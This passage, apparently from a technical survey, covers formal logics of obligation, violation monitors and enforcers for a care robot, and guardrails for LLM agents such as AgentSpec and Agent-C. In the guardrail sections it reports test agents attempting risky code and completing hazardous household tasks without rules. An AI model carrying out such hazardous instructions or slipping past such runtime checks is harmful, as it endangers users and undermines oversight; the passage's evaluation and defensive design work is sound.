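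The drawback is that a detector can no longer infer a duty from a conditional duty and a fact. "Doe kills his mother" and "given that he kills her, he must do it gently" do not together imply that he must kill her gently. That inference is called factual detachment. Deontic detachment starts from a duty instead of a fact, inferring O*q* from O*p* and O(*q* | *p*). Accepting both without restriction brings back Chisholm's contradiction. But a conditional duty is of little use if nothing ever follows from it, so defenders of this approach often allow factual detachment when *p* is settled and nobody can change it any more.

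This restriction should matter less for a detector than for a philosopher, because everything in a trace has already happened. By Saturday it is settled that you didn't help your friend on Friday, so the duty to apologise applies. Jones is a harder case because he has to decide whether to phone before it is settled whether he will go. Suppose he phones to say he is coming, then stays at home. The ban on saying so applies only once it is settled that he won't go, and by then the call is over. The detector reports that he didn't go but misses the misleading call.

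José Carmo and Andrew Jones proposed another solution in 2002, with one operator for what ought ideally to happen and a second for what ought to happen given what people have decided to do. Ideally, you ought to keep your promise and not apologise, but if you have decided to break it, you actually ought to apologise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" does not seem to have these two meanings, and that it is unclear which of them should guide a person's conduct. A person cannot follow both, because that would require both apologising and not apologising.

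### Fallback obligations

A fallback can also depend on a violation, not just on a fact. Governatori gives the example of an invented privacy act, modelled on Australian law. The act forbids collecting personal information without a court order, but a company that breaks this rule has a defence if it destroys the information before looking at it. If the rule said only "whoever collects personal information must destroy it", a company acting on a court order would have to destroy its evidence. Governatori therefore introduces a connective, ⊗, for duties that make up for violating another duty.

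SLEEC's "otherwise" is a connective of this type, because Feng and colleagues define the fallback as starting only when the original duty fails. Once the filming drone has missed its deadline for sounding the alarm, the duty to fly home replaces the duty to sound it, so the detector never combines the two into an odd requirement to do both.

This approach loses some information. A drone that never warns anyone but always flies home fulfils its rule every time. Governatori would call its conduct weakly compliant, meaning legal but less than ideal. SLEEC has no such intermediate category for a whole rule. A designer who wants to know how often the drone skips the warning has to log the missed deadlines separately, which is possible because the definition fixes the moment at which the warning became overdue.

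Doe's duty and the duty to destroy illegally collected information both arise after something forbidden has been done, so "otherwise" cannot express them and they need separate rules. When the ban and the duty to make amends are separate, a company that collects information illegally and then destroys it has violated the rule set, even though the act would excuse it.

### Defeasible rules

Much everyday reasoning about norms is provisional. People conclude that collecting the information was illegal, then learn of a court order and withdraw the conclusion. Ordinary logic never withdraws anything, since adding a premise cannot remove a conclusion. Defeasible logic can. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), which uses such a logic to guide learning agents, distinguishes three types of rule:

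- A *strict rule* has no exceptions. Killing gently is killing.
- A *defeasible rule* holds unless there is evidence to the contrary. Collecting personal information is forbidden.
- A *defeater* can block a defeasible conclusion but cannot establish one of its own. A doubtful court order might prevent the conclusion that the collection was illegal without showing that it was legal.

A computer can work out the conclusions in time proportional to the size of the rule set. The main drawback is that later information can overturn a verdict. If a court order reaches the file a week late, the detector may have to withdraw a violation it has already reported, and someone may already have acted on the report. Rule writers also have to decide which rule takes precedence when two defeasible rules conflict.

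### Exceptions to exceptions

SLEEC's "unless" gives a rule exceptions without a new kind of logic, but when there are several exceptions, their order needs care. Troquard and colleagues show how to compile such rules into ordinary logic, following the philosopher W. V. Quine in reading "unless" as "if not". On this reading, "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" means that she attends if she is not in Rome. The sentence also suggests that she stays away if she is in Rome, but that is not part of its meaning, because a speaker can add "though if she is in Rome she may attend remotely" without contradiction. The "if not" reading matches Feng and colleagues' rewriting of single exceptions.

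Their example is a robot that must open the curtains when the user asks, unless the user is undressed, in which case it must keep them closed and explain why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it must open them. Let *a* mean that the user asks, *d* that the user is dressed and *h* that the user is highly distressed. The compiled rule has three parts:

- *a* ∧ *d* → *o*
- *a* ∧ ¬*d* ∧ ¬*h* → *n* ∧ *e*
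- *a* ∧ ¬*d* ∧ *h* → *o*

Here *o* means that the robot has an obligation to open the curtains, *n* that it has an obligation not to, and *e* that it has an obligation to explain. These are ordinary statements with no O operator, so none of the paradoxes can arise. But the logic doesn't treat *o* and *n* as conflicting, so if another rule produced *o* at the same time as *n*, the result would contain both. De Sanctis and colleagues, who build on this translation, state such conflicts by hand, for example that the robot must never have obligations to open and to close the door at the same time.

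The compiled formula grows at most with the square of the rule's length. Deciding whether a given duty follows from a set of these rules is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. This may not matter for a small set, such as the nine rules of De Sanctis and colleagues' care robot.

The general pattern with two exceptions is:

```
when C0 then O0
unless C1 then O1
unless C2 then O2
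```

If C0 is false, the rule requires nothing. If C0 is true, the usual convention is that the last true exception takes precedence. Feng and colleagues' translation follows this convention exactly, since their second exception applies to everything before it. Troquard and colleagues treat C2 as an exception only to C1's exception, so C2 has no effect when C1 is false. They mention the other grouping in a footnote.

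| C1 | C2 | Feng and colleagues | Troquard and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | O0 | O0 |
| true | false | O1 | O1 |
| false | true | O2 | O0 |
| true | true | O2 | O2 |

The two translations differ only when C1 is false and C2 is true. This difference doesn't show in the curtain example because O0 and O2 are the same act, so a user who is dressed and distressed gets open curtains under both translations.

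The difference could matter in a hospital. De Sanctis and colleagues write that the last exception takes priority, but their program uses Troquard and colleagues' grouping. At mealtime, their robot reminds a patient who is not ready to eat. If the patient is asleep, it wakes them gently. If they are in REM sleep, it lets them sleep and informs a nurse, and if they are at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar), it alerts a nurse. If the patient is awake but at risk, the robot alerts the nurse when the last true exception takes priority. Under the program's grouping, the later exceptions apply only if the patient is asleep, so the robot only reminds the patient to eat.

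The program's grouping is sometimes better. In another rule, the robot closes the door for patients who care about privacy, but if the room is too warm, it asks to leave it open. The question would be pointless for a patient who never wanted the door closed. De Sanctis and colleagues also defend the grouping in their exercise rule, where the robot considers physical problems only after it has encouraged the patient. They leave severe problems to the robot's main program. Neither grouping suits every rule, so a rule writer should check each combination of conditions and write a separate rule for any hazard that always matters.

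### When two norms conflict

Two norms can also conflict when neither is an exception to the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a person who has promised to meet a friend for lunch and whose child starts choking. The promise still has some moral force, but the duty to the child overrides it. Standard deontic logic deals only with the duties that remain once all the considerations have been weighed, so it cannot represent the conflict.

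Some logics tolerate conflicts between duties by giving up one of the inference steps that would otherwise make everything obligatory. For instance, they may drop the rule that combines O*p* and O*q* into O(*p* ∧ *q*). This blocks harmless conclusions too. Suppose you have promised one friend that you will meet Jones and another that you won't. You also ought to visit Tom and, if you visit him, to give him a letter. You ought to give Tom the letter, which has nothing to do with Jones, but these logics can no longer derive that. Newer "adaptive" logics suspend the usual principles only for the conflicting duties.

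Ranking the norms is often simpler. Lawyers already do this when they hold that a specific law overrides a general one and a later law overrides an earlier one. For the care robot, a designer could rank R2 above R3, so that the robot calls for help in a fire even if a fallen user has refused a call. SLEEC has no ranking, so a designer would have to add fire as another exception to R3 and to every other rule that might block the call. A ranking needs to be written only once, but it is cruder, because it would also override the user's refusal when the smoke came from burnt toast.

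Defeasible logics usually rank individual rules. Formal argumentation treats each possible conclusion as an argument that other arguments can attack, and it accepts those that can be defended against every attack. Engineers working on self-driving cars have proposed "rulebooks", in which each rule scores how badly a possible journey violates it and higher-ranked rules take priority. A car may cross a solid line to avoid hitting a pedestrian, because avoiding the collision ranks higher. Crossing the line is acceptable only if the car had no better option, so a violation detector also needs information about the car's alternatives, which a trace of its actions doesn't contain.

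Legal norms often contradict or override one another, so it is hard to formalize them without a method for deciding which norm prevails. There is no agreement on which formal language represents norms best, according to *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022).

### Permission and the dispute over temporal logic

Permission matters to a violation detector, even though nobody violates a permission by using it or leaving it unused. Standard deontic logic treats an act as permitted if it is not forbidden, so every act is obligatory, optional or forbidden. Real legal systems, however, leave the status of some acts undecided. Before any law dealt with the matter, for example, it may have been undecided whether a website could store its users' search data. A detector has no rule to apply in such a case and reports no violation, and users can easily mistake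 that report for a ruling that the conduct is legal.

An explicit permission can cancel a ban, as the permission to drive for ten hours twice a week cancels the nine-hour limit. Other norms can also refer to it. For example, a section of Governatori's privacy act forbids collecting medical information unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information. Governatori uses this section to argue that plain temporal logic, the logic of "always" and "eventually", may not be suitable for checking compliance with real norms.

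The act divides conduct as follows:

| Conduct | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The company has a court order | Compliant |
| No order; it collects neither type of information | Compliant |
| No order; it collects personal information and then destroys it unread | Weakly compliant |
| No order; it collects personal information and does not destroy it | Violation |
| No order; it collects medical information | Violation |

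Suppose that a company without a court order collects personal and medical information on the same day, and later destroys the personal information unread. Destroying it excuses the collection of personal information but does not make that collection permitted, so the company was never allowed to collect medical information. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges and law professors, and all agreed that this was illegal.

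His translation into temporal logic does not detect the company's violation. A ban on an act becomes "the act never happens". Permission is the absence of a ban, so it becomes "it is not the case that the act never happens", which means "the act happens at some time". The section on medical information then includes the formula "if the company never collects personal information, it never collects medical information". The company did collect personal information, so the "if" part is false and the formula is true. The other formulas are true as well, so the company counts as compliant.

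Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the fault is in the translation. "Permitted" does not mean "will happen at some time", so a translation that equates them is bound to fail. They describe the three verdicts directly. Write C for a court order, A for collecting personal information, B for destroying it and D for collecting medical information. G means "at every moment from now on" and F means "now or at some later moment":

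- *Compliant*: G(C ∨ (¬C ∧ ¬A ∧ ¬D))
- *Weakly compliant*: F(¬C ∧ A) ∧ G((¬C ∧ A) → F B) ∧ G(¬C → ¬D)
- *Violation*: F(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬F B)))

Every possible course of events satisfies exactly one of the three formulas. The company's conduct satisfies the last, because at some moment it collects medical information without a court order. Alechina and colleagues add that a real law would set a time limit for destroying the information.

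Governatori had already conceded that his example rules out only one translation, and he had anticipated this sort of reply. He argued that anyone can write correct formulas after working out which courses of events are legal, but that a human has then done the legal reasoning and the logic adds nothing. In the abstract of a later talk, reproduced in ACSW's *Professor Guido Governatori*, he still maintains that temporal logic is unsuitable for real norms.

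On violation detection, Alechina and colleagues have the stronger argument, because a detector only has to classify conduct correctly, and their formulas do. Governatori's objection is stronger when the law changes. The act uses the phrase "permitted to collect personal information", but the formulas mention only "court order". If parliament later allowed collection with the person's consent, someone would have to notice that this also affects medical information and revise all three formulas. In a logic with explicit permissions, adding one rule would be enough. SLEEC also lacks explicit permissions, so its rules would need the same kind of revision unless the question of permission were hidden in a measure such as *mayCollectPersonalData*.

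*Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) extends temporal logic with violations, deadlines, repairs and punishments, and with variables that record when something happened. These variables match each deadline to its own violation, so when an obligation arises repeatedly, one late act does not settle several instances of it.

Temporal logic can already be used for large-scale monitoring. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024) reports that David Basin and colleagues checked several million log entries from a distributed computing platform against policies with more than 1,000 logical operators. Those policies came from engineers' informal descriptions of how the platform should behave, and getting them right took great care. As far as the paper's authors knew, nobody had yet done anything comparable with legal provisions.

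## How a program detects a violation

Feng and colleagues' definitions determine whether a finished trace violates R2, the rule that the care robot must call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. A monitor has to check for violations while the trace is still growing, and rereading the whole record after each event would be wasteful. For R2, the monitor needs to store only whether an alarm still lacks a call and how many seconds have passed since that alarm.

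### A state machine for R2

A state machine is a program that is always in one of a few states and moves between them when something happens. With clocks that it can reset and read, it becomes a *timed automaton*. The one for R2 has a single clock, *x*, which counts seconds, and three states:

- *Idle*: no alarm lacks a call. The machine starts here.
- *Pending*: an alarm has gone off and no call has followed yet.
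- *Violated*: the deadline has passed without a call.

| Current state | What happens | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | SmokeDetectorAlarm, with no call at the same moment | Pending; set *x* to 0 |
| Idle | anything else | Idle |
| Pending | CallEmergencySupport while *x* ≤ 120 | Idle |
| Pending | anything else while *x* < 120 | Pending; leave *x* running |
| Pending | *x* reaches 120 and there is no call | Violated |
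| Violated | anything | Violated |

Here is the machine at work on a trace with three alarms:

| Time | Event | Value of *x* | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | SmokeDetectorAlarm | set to 0 | Pending |
| 60 | SmokeDetectorAlarm | 50 | Pending |
| 95 | CallEmergencySupport | 85 | Idle |
| 200 | SmokeDetectorAlarm | set to 0 | Pending |
| 320 | none | 120 | Violated |
| 330 | CallEmergencySupport | not needed | Violated |

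The alarm at time 60 does not reset the clock. If it did, a detector that went off every minute would postpone the deadline forever, and the monitor would never report anything. One clock is enough because the oldest unanswered alarm has the earliest deadline, and a single call answers all the alarms before it. The Milan traffic norm needs a separate deadline for every entry into the zone, because a payment covers only one entry.

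At time 320 nothing happens in the house, and the machine changes state only because time has passed. A monitor therefore needs a timer as well as a stream of events. *Efficient Monitoring of Timed Properties* (Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues, 2022) defines the verdict as depending on the events so far and on the current time, which may be later than the last event. Fornara and colleagues get the same effect by treating the deadline as an event.

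A ban reverses the two outcomes. A machine for the ban in R3 would move to *Violated* if the robot calls during the four minutes and return to *Idle* if they pass without a call. For this ban, a second fall without assent should reset the clock, because the latest ban ends last.

### Violated, satisfied or undecided

A monitor sees only the beginning of a story, so it needs three verdicts:

- *Violated*: however the trace continues, the rule is broken.
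- *Satisfied*: however the trace continues, the rule is kept.
- *Undecided*: some continuations keep the rule and others break it.

The first two verdicts are final. *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) explains that a monitor can safely give one of them only if no later event could change it. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) describe a timed monitor as a machine that outputs its current verdict at each moment. In the machine for R2, *Violated* gives the verdict "violated", and both *Idle* and *Pending* give "undecided".

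No state gives "satisfied", because R2 applies to every smoke alarm and there could always be another one. An engineer can instead ask for a verdict on each alarm separately. In the trace above, the call at 95 satisfies the rule for the alarms at 10 and 60, while the alarm at 200 stays undecided until 320. R2 as a whole can be judged "satisfied" only when the robot is retired and the trace is complete. If a duty has no deadline, a monitor can never report a violation while the system is running. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) points out that for many such duties a standard monitor stays undecided forever.

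*Time for Timed Monitorability* (2025) makes an "undecided" verdict more informative by adding a time horizon, a time before which the verdict cannot become final. After an alarm at time 10, the horizon for R2 is 130, so checking for a final verdict before then is pointless.

Monitoring rules together can also produce a verdict earlier than monitoring them separately. Suppose the user falls at time 0 and refuses a call, and the smoke alarm goes off at time 30. R3 bans the call until 240, while R2 requires it by 150. Separate monitors for the two rules stay undecided until the robot calls or the time reaches 150. A monitor for both rules can report a violation at time 30, because no continuation satisfies both. The fault is in the rules, since the robot has done nothing wrong at that point.

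### Checking a design before anyone uses it

A *model checker* looks for violations before the robot is built. It takes a model of the design, which describes what the robot can do in each situation, and searches the model's possible behaviours for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it prints the trace as a counterexample.

Calinescu and colleagues give an example for the care robot. The engineers have drawn the design in RoboChart, a diagram language for robot software, and have accidentally given the robot's current task priority over emergencies. The model checker compares the design with R3, which requires a call within four minutes of a fall if the user assents, and finds this trace:

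| Minute | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | It is meal time; the user is free; the robot informs the user |
| 1 | The robot starts fetching ingredients; the user falls |
| 4 | The robot abandons the ingredients |
| 6 | The user assents; the robot calls emergency support |

The robot calls five minutes after the fall, one minute too late. It spent three of those minutes on pasta ingredients. If it had dropped that task at once and everything else had taken as long, it would have called after two minutes and complied.

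The checker lets engineers find this problem before anyone falls. A tester with a real robot might try a fall in an empty room and a fall at night, but never think to try one while the robot is fetching ingredients. The checker finds that case even if nobody thinks of it. However, *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) reports that people without technical training find counterexamples difficult to interpret. This is a problem for a method meant to include lawyers and nurses.

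A model checker can only establish facts about the model. Using software to translate a verified RoboChart model into code removes one source of differences between the model and the robot. The robot can still behave differently from the model if the telephone connection takes longer than the engineers assumed, or if the fall detector fails in poor light.

A monitor, by contrast, examines only the one course of events that actually takes place, but it examines the real system. It also takes less computation, and it works on a system whose internal design nobody has described, as Grosen and colleagues note. The last advantage matters most for agents built on large language models, because there is no compact diagram of what such an agent may do next.

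### From reporting to preventing

A monitor that reports a missed emergency call at time 320 may help an inspector, but it doesn't help a user whose house is on fire. An *enforcer* is a monitor that can also change what the system does.

Enforcing a ban is fairly simple, because the enforcer only has to check each act the robot is about to perform and block the forbidden ones. To enforce a duty, it has to bring about the required act, and it has to start before a violation occurs. An enforcer for R2 might place the call itself at 100 seconds. It would then need control of the telephone, and somebody would have to choose the 20-second margin, which the rule doesn't specify.

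SLEEC@run.time, the system that De Sanctis and colleagues built for their rehabilitation robot, determines what the robot must do as soon as the conditions of a rule hold. It has three main parts. The *monitor* turns sensor readings into the conditions used in the rules; for example, a temperature of 26 °C or more becomes "too warm". The *enforcer* sends these conditions to a server that runs the rules as an abstract state machine and returns the duties that apply. The *executor* translates each duty into tasks, which the robot performs before anything else it had planned. Designers can upload a new set of rules without changing the rest of the robot's software.

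De Sanctis and colleagues tested the system on 750 cases. Each case gave random values to the conditions in the robot's nine rules and listed the duties that should follow. A small wheeled robot stood in for the care robot, and a program simulated its perception and actions. The system produced the expected duty in every case. The duty arrived an average of 76.1 milliseconds after the conditions changed, and at most 104 milliseconds after. Running the rules took 1.68 milliseconds on average. Most of the remaining time was probably spent passing data between programs.

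Tests on 110 artificial rule sets measured how the delay grows with the number of clauses, where a clause is either a basic rule or one of its exceptions. The largest sets had 1,200 clauses. The time needed to run the rules grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses (the fitted exponent was 2.07), so twice as many clauses take about four times as long. This should rarely matter in practice, because artificial rule sets about as large as the biggest published one used for comparison, which has 39 rules for a car, took 15 milliseconds on average.

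A more serious limitation is that time limits do not yet work on the humanoid robot De Sanctis and colleagues used in their demonstration. The 750 tests show that the software selects the right duty, but not that a robot performs it on time.

### AgentSpec

Many AI agents act by calling tools, which are programs that send money, run code or look up a customer's order. A guardrail can intercept such a call before the tool runs. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a rule language for this purpose. One of their rules concerns an agent that can transfer money:

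```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is the event that activates the rule, here an attempted transfer. The check is a condition that is true when something is wrong, here that the recipient is not a family member (the exclamation mark means "not"). The enforcement is AgentSpec's response, which can be to stop the agent, ask the user, carry out a prescribed action, or have the language model reconsider its plan.

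Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on three types of agent, including one that runs code. They gave that agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, such as copying sensitive files. The agent refused many of them, but by the paper's counts it tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of those attempts, or 79%. The paper reports a headline figure of over 90%, probably because it leaves out two categories in which the agent ran code 58 times but the code did not contain the fault in question. Leaving them out raises the share to 91%. The rules also flagged some programs that the researchers inspected and judged harmless, including all 24 in a category on unsafe ways of loading data.

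The household agent was given hazardous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop. Without rules, it completed up to 79% of the hazardous tasks, depending on the type of hazard. With rules, it completed none. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%, a relative drop of about 7%. In eight driving scenarios where a self-driving system had broken a traffic law or failed to finish its journey, the rules prevented the failure every time. Evaluating the conditions took less than three milliseconds on average for the code and household agents.

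Writing rules by hand takes effort, so Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1, a model that newer ones have long since overtaken, write them. Its rules caught 87.26% of the risky code and prevented five of the eight driving failures. For household tasks they had a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%. Precision is the share of flagged tasks that really were hazardous, and recall is the share of hazardous tasks that the rules flagged. (The paper also gives 95.56% as the share of risky tasks stopped, but on the usual definitions that share is the recall.)

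These mistakes are instructive because people who write rules make them too. Some rules covered only the sensitive files named in the examples and missed similar ones. A rule about misplacing lighted candles did not check whether the candle was lit. The model was told to prevent unsafe results from pouring liquids, but it banned all pouring, including watering the plants. A speed limit for fog and rain applied only in the fast lane.

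### Agent-C

An AgentSpec rule about transfers checks the transfer that the agent is about to make. Many policies instead govern the sequence of an agent's actions. For example, a shop may require its customer-service agent to identify a customer before opening an order. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Agent-C for such policies. Its language has constructs such as "Before" and "After", and its rules can refer to the results of earlier tool calls and to the current contents of a database. The shop's rule requires that an earlier search found the customer and that this customer owns the order.

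Agent-C checks each tool call while the language model is generating it:

1. The model writes the name of a tool and the details of the call.
2. Agent-C adds the proposed call to the trace and looks up any facts that the rules need.
3. A *solver*, a program that searches for ways to make a set of formulas true, determines whether any continuation of this trace could satisfy all the rules.
4. If one could, the tool runs. If not, Agent-C discards the call and the model tries again.

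In terms of the three verdicts, Agent-C blocks a call only if the call would change the verdict to "violated". This test suits "Before" rules because nothing the agent does later can repair a violation, such as opening an order without first identifying the customer. "After" rules, such as one requiring the agent to close every file it opens, are harder to enforce. Agent-C lets the agent open a file because the agent could still close it later, but it cannot make the model do so. If the agent stops before closing the file, the session ends in an error state. Kamath and colleagues' proof that sessions comply with the rules covers only sessions that end normally.

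The tests of Agent-C covered 165 ordinary customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, plus 34 tasks in which a user tries to obtain something forbidden, such as details of another person's order. Without a guardrail, two models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, followed the policies 77.4% and 83.7% of the time, averaged over all 199 tasks. With Agent-C, both reached 100%. The share of ordinary tasks completed without breaking a policy also rose, from 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5, according to the conference abstract. A restriction can make an agent more useful because a blocked model often finds a permitted route to the same goal, for example by identifying the customer before opening the order.

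With Qwen3-32B, an open model, the guardrail raised the average time for an ordinary task from 333 seconds to 480. Writing the rules may be easier for Agent-C than for AgentSpec. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the shop's policies into Agent-C's language, and an agent scored the same under those rules as under the hand-written ones.

### What the scores measure

These scores mostly measure whether a system's behaviour agrees with the rules as somebody encoded them. They are not evidence that the rules were the right ones, and checking that requires a different kind of test.

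SLEEC@run.time got a perfect score on tests whose expected answers came from the same reading of the rules that the software uses. If a patient was awake but at risk of low blood sugar, the test would therefore count as a success if the robot only reminded the patient to eat, and as a failure if it alerted a nurse.

Agent-C's 100% compliance score follows almost directly from its design. A lower score would have meant a programming error or a policy that the rules failed to capture. An agent can also follow every policy and still be of little use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Agent-C never broke a policy on the airline tasks, but it completed only about 44% of them.

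AgentSpec's scores depend less directly on the encoding because the hazards came from a separate benchmark, but Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of those same hazards. When Kamath and colleagues encoded the shop's and the airline's policies in AgentSpec, agents with three open models followed the policies in only 65% to 86% of ordinary tasks. Some of the policies depend on facts in a database, which Kamath and colleagues say AgentSpec's rules cannot express, so the lower figures do not mean that AgentSpec had become worse at applying its rules. A score of 100% on one set of rules is therefore a poor predictor of the score on another set.

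Monitors contain bugs like any other program, so it is still worth testing whether they apply the encoded rule correctly. A good way is to compare a monitor with one written by other people. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) does this with its monitor for agents that plan simulated medical evacuations. The monitor checks rules such as a ban on launching without a recent clearance. The paper translates the rules and traces for MonPoly, an existing monitoring program, and compares the results. A disagreement would expose a bug in one of the programs, but the comparison can't detect an error in the rule itself, because both programs apply the same rule.

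### When the sensors are wrong

Every system described so far treats its input as correct. The tests of SLEEC@run.time excluded the robot's own perception so that perception errors would not affect the results. In a real home, those errors will affect the verdict even if the monitor applies its rules perfectly.

The effect of an error depends on which part of the rule it affects. If the fall detector misses a fall, *HumanOnFloor* never appears in the trace, so R3 never applies and the monitor reports nothing while the user lies on the floor. If the speech recogniser transcribes "yes" as "no", the duty to call for help becomes a ban on calling. The monitor then reports a violation if the robot calls for help, but not if it leaves the user on the floor.

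False alarms can outnumber real events even when a detector is good. Suppose a detector catches 95% of falls and raises one false alarm a week, and the user falls twice a year. It will report about 54 falls a year, of which 52 never happened. Most of the R3 violations that the monitor reports may then involve a person who had not fallen.

Errors also accumulate when a rule has several conditions. In De Sanctis and colleagues' robot, the mealtime rule depends on four readings of the patient's state. If each reading were correct 95% of the time, independently of the others, all four would be correct only about 81% of the time. Only some wrong readings change the robot's duty.

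Checks on software agents can be wrong. One AgentSpec rule examines a program's text to detect whether it prints material from an untrusted website. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that tracing how data moves through the program would be more accurate. Agent-C assumes that no other process changes the database its rules rely on. If an order's owner changes between the check and the call, the agent may show the order to the wrong person even though the solver approved the call.

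One remedy is to let the monitor report that a fact is unknown. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) shows that a standard monitor can give a wrong final verdict when it cannot observe everything. The paper's alternative distinguishes "known to be true", "known to be false" and "not known", and it withholds the final verdict when the missing fact matters. Grosen and colleagues adapt their monitor to clocks of limited precision. If a clock may be wrong by a second, for example, a call recorded half a second after the deadline may have been on time, so the correct verdict is "inconclusive". SLEEC cannot express this uncertainty because every measure in it always has a value.

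A monitor that only reports can more easily return "unknown" than an enforcer can. An enforcer must either allow the call or block it, so its designers must decide in advance which error they prefer. When a smoke alarm goes off, an unnecessary call is plainly better than a missed fire. But if a person is on the floor and the robot could not make out their answer, calling might override a refusal, and not calling might leave them without help.

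## Writing a rule set and testing it for conflicts and gaps

Rule writers can find the contradiction between R2 and R3 before anyone builds the robot. A monitor that checks both rules together can also report it, but only once somebody is lying on the floor and the smoke alarm is ringing.

### From principles to rules

Calinescu and colleagues describe a procedure for a team of ethicists, lawyers, sociologists, engineers, regulators and users:

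1. List what the system can sense and do.
2. Choose the principles that matter for it, from sources such as data protection law, professional codes, religious doctrine and UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI.
3. Choose a proxy for each principle and match it to one of the system's capabilities.
4. Write rules for how the system should use that capability.

Autonomy was one of the principles for the care robot, and its proxy was the user's assent. The team matched this proxy to the measure *humanAssents*, which led to the exception in R3.

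Capabilities can also create a need for new norms. A camera that detects falls also films visitors, so the team has to consider their privacy. Norms can require new capabilities too. The engineers wanted a robot that helps with cooking, and later work on its norms added the meal-time reminder and the check on whether the user is busy. Calinescu and colleagues recommend cancelling the project if the team cannot find an acceptable combination of rules and capabilities, and they consider that a good outcome of the procedure.

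Working through every capability in this way tends to produce a lot of rules. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2024) describes two cases. A philosopher and a psychologist wrote 19 rules without guidance for an app that monitors patients with chronic lung disease. A lawyer and a doctor followed the procedure and wrote 57 rules for a robot that helps people with dementia. The first set contained no conflicts, while the second contained 24 conflicts and 12 redundant rules and was too large to check by hand.

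The pairs then swapped systems and combined the procedure with automatic tests. They ended up with 28 rules for the app and 26 for the robot and resolved every fault the tests found, but the work took at least twice as long. Two pairs working on two different systems are weak evidence, but a more thorough search for rules plausibly also produces more contradictions between them.

### Five tests

Feng and colleagues built a method called N-Check on their trace definitions. It applies five tests to a rule set *R*. Let L(*R*) be the set of all traces that fulfil every rule in *R*.

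Two of the tests need extra input from the team. A *purpose* is something the system must be able to do, and a concern is something it must not do. The team writes both in the same form, for example:

```
exists UserFallen while not LeaveUser within 30 minutes
```

This purpose is that the robot can stay with a fallen user for half an hour. A trace with no fall fulfils any rule about falls, but it does not satisfy this statement, because "exists" requires the fall to happen. Let L(*p*) be the set of traces that satisfy a purpose *p*, and L(*c*) the set that satisfy a concern *c*. The tests are:

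- *Redundancy*: L(*R* without *r*) ⊆ L(*R*). Removing rule *r* would not permit anything new.
- *Conflict in every situation*: no trace in L(*R*) triggers *r*. Whenever *r* applies, some rule gets broken. Feng and colleagues call this a vacuous conflict.
- *Conflict in some situations*: there is a possible history in which *r* has just been triggered and no rule has been broken yet, but no continuation of it is in L(*R*).
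- *Over-restriction*: L(*R*) ∩ L(*p*) = ∅. No trace achieves the purpose and fulfils all the rules.
- *Insufficiency*: L(*R*) ∩ L(*c*) ≠ ∅. At least one trace fulfils all the rules and still contains the undesirable behaviour.

Feng and colleagues illustrate most of these with a rule that a dressing robot must open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, unless the user is underdressed. The rule is redundant if two other rules require the robot to signal at once that it will open them, with the same exception, and to open them within 20 minutes of the signal. If the 20 minutes became 40, the rule would no longer be redundant. If another rule forbade opening the curtains for 40 minutes after any request, the two would conflict whenever the original rule applied.

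Two rules together defeat the purpose of having the robot stay with a fallen user for 30 minutes. One requires the robot to call support within 10 minutes of a fall, and the other requires it to leave the user within 15 minutes of calling. The robot must therefore leave within 25 minutes of the fall.

The curtain rule also shows insufficiency, because its exception does not forbid opening the curtains. A team worried about privacy could write this concern:

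```
exists OpenCurtainRequest and underDressed
while OpenCurtain within 30 minutes
```

A trace in which the robot exposes the user fulfils the rule and satisfies the concern, so the rule is insufficient.

### One question for a solver

Four of the five tests ask whether any trace satisfies a list of constraints:

| Test | Constraints | Fault if |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy of *r* | All the other rules hold, and *r* is broken | no trace exists |
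| Conflict in every situation | All rules hold, and *r* is triggered | no trace exists |
| Over-restriction | All rules hold, and the purpose is achieved | no trace exists |
| Insufficiency | All rules hold, and the concern occurs | a trace exists |

N-Check translates the constraints into logical formulas about events and their times. The curtain rule becomes "for every request at a time *t* when the user is not underdressed, the curtains are opened at some time between *t* and *t* + 30". A solver then searches for a trace that makes all the formulas true. If it finds one, the trace shows the team what might happen. If no trace exists, the solver produces a proof, and N-Check highlights the parts of the rules that the proof used. For example, if two rules conflict at any temperature, N-Check leaves a condition about temperature unhighlighted, so the team knows that changing it won't help.

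Conflicts that arise only in some situations are harder to find, because the solver has to find a history for which *every* continuation fails. As a shortcut, N-Check has the solver look for a moment when a rule is triggered and its response is already blocked. This works because each time limit covers an unbroken stretch of time, so a duty becomes impossible once bans cover all the time left to fulfil it. Every conflict found this way is real, but the shortcut misses conflicts in which nothing is blocked yet when the rule is triggered.

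### The fall and the fire

Suppose the user falls at minute 0 without assenting, and the smoke alarm goes off at minute *a*. R2 requires a call between *a* and *a* + 2, and R3 forbids one from 0 to 4. If *a* + 2 ≤ 4, no permitted moment is left, so the rules conflict when the alarm goes off within two minutes of the fall.

| Alarm | R2 requires a call between | R3 forbids a call between | Time left for the call |
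|---|---|---|---|
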